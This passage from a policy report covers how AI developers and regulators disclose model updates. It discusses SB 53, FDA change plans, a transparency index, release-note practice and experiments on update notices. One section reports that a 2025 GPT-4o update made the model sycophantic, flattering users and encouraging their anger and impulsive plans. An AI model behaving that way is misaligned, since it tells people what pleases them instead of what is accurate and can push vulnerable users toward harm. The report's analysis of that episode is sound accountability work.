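SB 53 also doesn't require a report when a developer withdraws a model, and it doesn't cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a developer can't stay below the limit by leaving the final stages of training out of the count. But the count only determines whether a model is a frontier model. A small amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour considerably, and the law gives no figure for when a change becomes substantial.

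The department must recommend any updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It does not have to review the term "substantially modified." The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions directly, while the final law leaves that to the legislature.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required report. Outdated statements are harder to penalise. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An outdated statement was by definition true or reasonable when the developer made it, so it probably falls within the exemption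 if the developer just leaves it online. The section doesn't cover false statements about ordinary abilities.

SB 53 sets more specific deadlines for other documents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish any "material modification" within 30 days, with their reasons. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the law doesn't define this term either. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

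### How a planned change to a medical device reaches its users

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission before making a significant change to a device. Since 2022, they have been able to get this permission in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The agency issued the current version in August 2025.

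The consultancy StarFish Medical describes one of the FDA's examples, software that monitors patients in intensive care. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a monitor catches 95% of emergencies and raises six false alarms per patient each day. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer than four without missing more emergencies.

1. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the monitor. The plan describes the change, the data and tests it will use, the results the new version must achieve, and the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the planned change together with the device.
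2. The original label tells users that the monitor uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change how it performs. A public summary describes the planned changes and how users will hear about them.
3. The manufacturer retrains the monitor. In testing, the new version still catches 95% of emergencies and raises three false alarms a day. Since it meets the requirements, the manufacturer records the change and releases it without a new application.
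4. The manufacturer revises the label to describe the change, the data behind it and the monitor's current performance. It then informs users in the way the plan specified, for example through new instructions or a version history.

If the new version caught only 93% of emergencies, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. A new function, such as predicting an emergency an hour ahead, would probably need a separate application because the plan doesn't cover it.

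In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also list monitoring after release and criteria for going back to the earlier version. These would help with errors the tests missed, such as a drop in accuracy among elderly patients.

Of the rules that already apply, only the FDA's policy calls for giving users a new performance figure when performance changes. Article 13 of the AI Act should do something similar for high-risk systems once it applies. The FDA's policy still has gaps. The guidance is not binding, although the FDA can require particular labelling when it authorises a device. The plan sets the timing, so there is no general deadline. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the label and the public summary. A version history may also be of little use to a nurse who doesn't know there is a new version.

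The process works best when a device has a narrow purpose and changes in distinct steps. Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the FDA had authorised change plans through all three of its main routes to market but had not authorised any "adaptive" AI device, which keeps learning while in use. A chatbot developer would find it much harder to write a change plan, because nobody can set a minimum accuracy for every task users might try.

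### What developers disclose about versions and changes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, using each company's main model in the first half of 2025. All 13 published a change log, but six had no public policy on version numbers and the withdrawal of old models.

| Company | Total score (of 100) | Release questions (of 8) | Version and withdrawal policy |
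|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 8 | yes |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 7 | yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | 6 | yes |
| Google | 41 | 7 | yes |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | no |
| OpenAI | 35 | 5 | yes |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 5 | no |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | no |
| Alibaba | 26 | 5 | yes |
| Mistral | 18 | 3 | no |
| Midjourney | 14 | 5 | no |
| xAI | 14 | 4 | no |

The release questions cover topics such as the change log, version policy, terms of use and future plans. Companies answered 69% of them satisfactorily, while their average total score was about 41.

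Amazon lost its point for version policy between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index. In 2024, it had promised to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. For the newer Nova models, it said in its response to the index that it did not publicly disclose a version policy, although its Bedrock service labels each model with a life-cycle stage. Amazon now discloses less, but this doesn't prove that customers received less notice.

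Total scores in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, Stanford CRFM, 2025) are a poor guide to whether transparency fell across the industry. The average fell 17 points from 2024, but the 2025 edition replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made others stricter and covered a different mix of companies. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, although the new questions affect that comparison too.

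A perfect result on change logs also reveals little about how complete the logs are, because the index gives a company its point for publishing a log, regardless of how many real changes are missing from it. Anthropic had a change log in 2025, yet when Vasilyev found that Claude Opus 5 scored decisions differently on five days in 2026, nothing in the interface indicated a change. The question about version policy combines version numbers with withdrawal, so it can't show how many companies promise notice before they remove a model.

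Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than the others, averaging 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of the model's risks. Under the AI Act, business customers that build on a model also receive documentation that ordinary users don't. Wan and colleagues expect the Act to make developers disclose more about training data, but note that it requires them to publish little else.

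### Whether every change should be covered

The main argument for covering every change is that a developer can't know which ones will matter. An update that raises overall accuracy can still harm a doctor who relied on the old model for elderly patients. If the law covered only "substantial" changes, the developer would probably treat that update as an improvement and have no reason to warn her. Users can't be expected to notice the change themselves, since participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study were no better than chance at telling whether a model had changed.

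The main argument against is that people stop reading when most notices don't concern them. Suppose a notice takes r minutes to read, has a probability q of affecting something the reader does, and saves L minutes if it does. Reading it is worthwhile only if

qL > r.

A notice might take two minutes to read and save a user three hours if it is relevant. If the developer sends ten notices a year and one is relevant, reading each saves 18 minutes on average. If the law requires 200 and still only one is relevant, the average saving falls to 0.9 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to read a notice. The user can then reasonably ignore them all, but will miss the relevant one.

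This is an argument against sending people a notice about every change, but not against recording every change in a public log. Even if most people never opened the log, a user whose spreadsheet prompts stopped working could check what changed that week. A librarian could check a course page against the log, and a researcher could find out which model a product used on the day of a test.

The cost depends on what developers would have to report. They already know when they replace a model, remove a tool or change a default setting, so publishing a dated entry for each change should cost little. Measuring how each change affects users costs much more, and no set of tests could cover everything people do with a chatbot. Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than for training methods. In its response to the index, Google said that disclosing its computing power could help competitors work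 out its approach, but a statement that a chatbot can no longer open certain files carries no such risk.

Stricter duties could also make capability statements less useful. A developer that risks a fine whenever a specific claim goes out of date may switch to warnings that the model "may make mistakes", which are as vague as those in the guide for judges. Developers could also delay small improvements and release them together to avoid paperwork. A rule that only required a dated log would give them less reason to do either than one that penalised every outdated sentence.

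A complete public log is therefore easier to justify than a full report or a direct notice after every change. More demanding duties make sense where a mistake could cause serious harm and the developer can measure performance on a defined task, as with the intensive-care monitor. None of the three regimes requires a complete public log for chatbots. There seems to be no study of whether any of these rules has made users' beliefs about an AI system more accurate.

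## Ways to tell users what has changed

The AI Act, SB 53 and the FDA's policy leave chatbot developers largely free to decide what to tell ordinary users about an update. Users therefore depend on the change notices that developers choose to write, which describe what a system can newly do, no longer does or now does differently. A notice can be honest and still miss the most important change, as happened with an update to ChatGPT in 2025.

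### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company's *Model Release Notes* described better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better timing when saving memories, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

The new version was "sycophantic", or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. A release note on 29 April gave "overly agreeable responses" as the reason. Anyone who relied on the release notes learned of the problem only after OpenAI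 had started restoring the old version.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and admitted that the release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce all future updates to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. Later in the post, it makes a weaker promise to "try to communicate" subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT.

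Willison (2025) welcomed the prospect that "we are finally going to get release notes". OpenAI already had a page of them, but some entries contained almost no information. In August 2024, it described a GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and added that it was still researching how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

### How OpenAI's later notes compare with its promise

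OpenAI has since announced some very small changes. In March 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". But it missed or delayed others:

- **o4-mini:** On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of this model that it had released less than a week earlier. The page has no entry for the release, only for the withdrawal.
- **GPT-5.2 Thinking:** On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the model's reasoning at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third, Extended. The first entry about this is dated 4 February, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for hard questions got less reasoning than they had asked for.

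The promise to explain limitations has been kept less well. Only two entries published between the promise and August 2026 have a section on limitations, both from June 2025. One warned that an update to voice mode might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice still sometimes produced gibberish or sounds resembling advertisements. The other listed features that the new o3-pro model lacked.

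From October 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI published six notes about new or changed Instant models, the faster models in ChatGPT. None lists a kind of question that the model answers worse than before, although the last one says that the canvas editor no longer works with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page, list three improvements and no limitations for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Pro.

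OpenAI may still have kept its promise, which covered only known limitations. But readers can't tell whether it looked for losses and found none, found some and left them out, or didn't look. OpenAI could have settled this with one sentence about what it had tested.

### A notice that most users did not act on

Anthropic used a message inside Claude Code, its programming tool, to explain why it had changed the default amount of reasoning. On 4 March 2026, it lowered the default from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic then added notices at startup and made the control for the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

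Some of those users may have read the notice and preferred faster answers. Others may have ignored it, or not known how much reasoning their work needed. Anthropic had no comparison group without notices, so it can't tell these explanations apart. Its experience still suggests that a notice does little to make up for a bad default.

The message may also have misled some people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that two other changes caused complaints. A bug introduced on 26 March, while the lower default was still in place, made Claude lose its earlier reasoning after every turn in some sessions. An instruction added on 16 April limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and reduced the quality of Claude's code. A user who had read about the lower default could easily have blamed it for the forgetfulness, but changing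 the setting would not have fixed the bug.

Anthropic has since set up an account on X, and discussion threads on the software site GitHub, to explain such decisions. Like OpenAI's 2023 social media announcement of its browsing feature, these will mostly reach people who already follow the company closely.

### What designers recommend

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines. Under Guideline 14, designers should limit disruptive changes when they update a system. Under Guideline 18, they should tell users when the system "adds or updates its capabilities", which leaves out abilities it loses. Microsoft's *Guideline 18*, a longer version for designers, partly fills this gap with a warning that an update can make performance worse in some areas even if it improves overall. Its example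 of a useful notice is for a fitness tracker that used to miscount steps on hills and stairs. Once the developer has fixed this, owners need to know that they can rely on the count there.

To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of them in 20 popular products. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it violated one. The practitioners could therefore recognise the guidelines in real products, but the study did not measure whether notices help people decide when to trust a system. Some practitioners also found Guideline 14 hard to judge in a single session, because updates become visible only over time.

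The *People + AI Guidebook*, from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), recommends "re-boarding", which means introducing existing users to a product again after a change they would notice. That threshold seems wrong for AI updates, because people are poor at noticing that a model has changed, and the most harmful errors are often ones they don't see. It would be better to re-board users when a change would alter a decision they make, such as whether to check an answer.

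The guidebook's advice on timing is more useful. Google PAIR recommends short messages that appear when a feature becomes relevant, rather than a long list at the start. It also offers a template for introducing a product, with one line for what the product can't do "right now". But the next line tells users the product will become more relevant to them over time, which an update can make false. The guidebook draws partly on dozens of unpublished Google studies, so outsiders can't check how much evidence supports each recommendation.

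Mohanty and colleagues argue that users learn too little from labels such as "old" and "new". They suggest describing how an update will affect people's work, or naming models by character, such as "creative" or "precise". They also propose software that would let users test their theories about a model. For example, someone who suspects that a face-recognition model relies on hats could see how the results change without the hat. They present all of this as future work. They also want to find out whether users prefer a worse model when a developer calls it new.

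### Who each notice reaches

The table compares six kinds of notice. "Proposal" marks an idea supported by reasoning or design experience, not by a test of how it affects users' decisions.

| Notice | Who sees it | What it can correct | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | people who look them up | a belief the reader already doubts | common practice |
| Version name and date | everyone who uses the product | the belief that nothing has changed | diary study of ten users |
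| Expiry date on guidance | readers of courses and manuals | reliance on an old page | proposal |
| Examples of newly possible and newly failing tasks | people who open the notice | wrong beliefs about particular tasks | experiment with a simulated agent |
| Notice at the moment of use | people about to do an affected task | a decision they are about to make | design advice and Anthropic's experience |
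| Notice after an earlier failure | people who may have given up | an outdated "cannot" | proposal |

A version name is useful only if it changes when the model does. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o under the same name, so a user who checked the name that April would have seen no sign of an update. A date beside the name would have shown that the model had changed. Even an accurate name doesn't show changes to settings. Claude Code's model, for example, stayed the same when a default setting changed.

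The model's name should also appear beside each answer, because a product can switch models between answers. According to OpenAI's notes from March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models that month, old conversations continued automatically on newer ones. In both cases, a user could have judged one model by another's answers. However, users can't learn from a name how two models differ, as the conflicting theories of the ten users in Mohanty and colleagues' study show.

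Expiry dates could help people who learn about a system from someone else. A lecturer might write: "Checked on 3 November 2026 with the free version of ChatGPT. Check again before relying on this after 3 January 2027." To take an invented rate, if 5% of a guide's capability statements go out of date each month, about 90% will still hold after two months (0.95² ≈ 0.90) but only 54% after a year. Statements about tools may go out of date at a different rate from statements about legal reasoning. An expiry date helps only if the author repeats the check before extending it. The judiciary of England and Wales put new dates on its guide while keeping the old claim about legal analysis.

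Developers could notify users when a new model can do a task that an earlier one failed. Unlike notices inside the product, these messages could reach people who have stopped using it. Suppose a user asked a chatbot to read a scanned form, marked the answer as wrong and never returned. With the user's permission, the developer could run the same request on the new model and send a message if it succeeds. Messaging selected users is feasible, as OpenAI showed in September 2026 when it emailed subscribers whose usage allowances were about to change.

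Messages telling users that a chatbot has improved at a task would serve the developer's commercial interests, since they bring customers back. A fair system would also warn people who often use the chatbot for a task it now does worse. These warnings matter more for safety, because the people who receive them may have stopped checking the answers. Both kinds of message require the developer to keep records of what people asked, which some users would reasonably refuse. Neither helps with errors that nobody noticed or reported.

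### Experiments on showing people the difference

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether examples help people judge an update. Each participant watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a board and avoid lava, then corrected moves they disagreed with. The software used the corrections to choose a replacement from a set of trained agents. Participants went through five such updates, knowing that each replacement might be better or worse.

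The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group only read that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new agents side by side and decided which to keep. One of these groups saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

The researchers then compared the agents' average scores on 18 boards. When the new agent was worse, people who had seen the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who had seen the same board as before were right only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Seeing the same board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. A chatbot user who repeats one favourite question after an update may make a similar mistake, because the test shows whether that answer has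 improved but little about the rest.

People's satisfaction was a poor guide to which demonstration helped. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw a demonstration. People who saw the same board rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their corrections, but they were worse at rejecting harmful updates.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. The group that had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, but its lead over the same-board group and the text-only group was not statistically significant (p = 0.068 and 0.078). The evidence that examples help people judge an update is therefore stronger than the evidence that examples change how much people rely on the system.

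It also can't show whether a written notice works. The software automatically adopted every update for the group that only read a notice, so these people made no choice that could be right or wrong. A chatbot is also much harder to summarise than an agent on a small board. A developer could show old and new answers to the same questions, but would first have to find the questions that reveal the most important differences.

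Other experiments suggest that the wording of a notice matters. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites a study by Kocielnik and colleagues, which found that people's willingness to accept imperfect AI depends on how designers present its expected errors. It also cites a study by He and colleagues, which found that a smooth conversational interface for exploring an AI's advice can increase overreliance. A chatbot that explains its own update in a friendly conversation might therefore make users more trusting without making them better informed. This is an extrapolation, because neither finding, as summarised in that paper, concerns a model update.

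### A notice for 400 tasks

Suppose that a developer gives an old and a new model the same 400 typical office tasks. The figures are invented.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 260 | 20 | 280 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The developer could truthfully announce that accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. That increase reflects a net gain of 60 tasks, but it doesn't show that the new model gained 80 tasks and lost 20. The announcement would also be true if the model had gained 60 and lost none, or gained 120 and lost 60. The compatibility score, 260/280 or about 0.93, shows that there are new errors but not where they are.

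Sorting the results by type of task shows where users need to be careful.

| Task | Number | Old model right | New model right | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | 120 | 72 (60%) | 114 (95%) | 42 | 0 |
| Summaries | 120 | 84 (70%) | 108 (90%) | 26 | 2 |
| Emails | 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) | 12 | 0 |
| Deadlines in contracts | 80 | 68 (85%) | 50 (62.5%) | 0 | 18 |

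Eighteen of the 20 new errors concern deadlines in contracts. With only 80 such tasks, the new accuracy of 62.5% is uncertain, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%. All of it is below the 75% reliance threshold of someone who gains an hour from a right answer and loses three from a wrong one. A short notice could read:

> The new model, in use from 12 November 2026, is **better** at spreadsheet formulas, summaries and emails. It got 290 of 320 test tasks right, up from 212, so if one of these failed before, it is worth trying again. The model is **worse** at deadlines in contracts, where it got 50 of 80 test tasks right, down from 68. It often counts from the wrong day, so you will need to check every date yourself. It has **not been tested** on scanned documents or languages other than English.

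The next table shows how much the notice helps a user with that 75% threshold who does all 400 tasks. The user knew how well the old model did each type of task, so they accepted only its answers about contracts.

| What the user hears | Answers the user accepts | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | contract deadlines | −40 |
| "Accuracy rose from 70% to 85%" | all | 160 |
| The notice by task type | all except contract deadlines | 200 |

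With the full notice, for example, the user gains 290 hours from right answers and loses 90 hours from 30 wrong ones. The headline alone provides most of the benefit for someone who does all four kinds of work. But a paralegal who uses the chatbot only for contract deadlines would lose half an hour per answer on average, and the headline would make them more confident.

### Objections to change notices

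Users already get too many notices. OpenAI published 16 entries in its ChatGPT release notes on 29 September 2026, and only one of them announced a new model. Someone looking for a change in how ChatGPT reads contracts would have had to read past entries about a new subscription plan and shareable profiles. Besides keeping a full log, developers could show each user only the changes that affect their current task. In the example, the warning about deadlines would appear when someone uploads a contract. The software would sometimes fail to recognise a contract, so the full notice would still have to be easy to find.

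A second objection is that developers will use notices as advertising. OpenAI's description of the April 2025 update shows that a company can present a change in behaviour as an improvement, and Singer and colleagues' driving experiment shows that one-sided information can raise expectations too far. Requiring developers to report losses beside gains, with the same kind of figures, would make notices harder to use as advertising, but developers would still choose the tests. Independent testers could check some of the results if the old model remained available. Developers may also have their own reason to be candid. *The Belief Update Gate* cites an argument by Cooper and colleagues that changes in trust depend on what users expected as well as on results. If so, an exaggerated announcement could make the first failure more damaging to trust.

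The tests may also miss what users do. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Anthropic's tests and internal use also failed at first to reproduce the problems that Claude Code users reported. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop.

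A notice written on release day can cover only what the developer has tested, so the example lists untested areas, and the developer should revise the notice as users report problems. OpenAI could have added a warning to its release note on Sunday 27 April, when it knew enough to change the system prompt.

A notice can raise trust without improving understanding. According to *Assessing Policy Updates*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) found in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* that merely telling people about a model update can help restore their trust after errors. This is useful if the update fixed the errors, but if it didn't, the notice could lead people to rely on a system that still makes them.

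Researchers could test for this problem by giving some people the headline from the 400-task example, some the notice by task type and some no notice, then showing all of them the same answers from the new model. A good notice would lead people to accept more of the 80 newly right answers and fewer of the 20 newly wrong ones. If they accepted more of both, the notice would have raised their trust without showing them where to be careful. Asking users whether they trust the new model, or found the notice helpful, would not reveal this.
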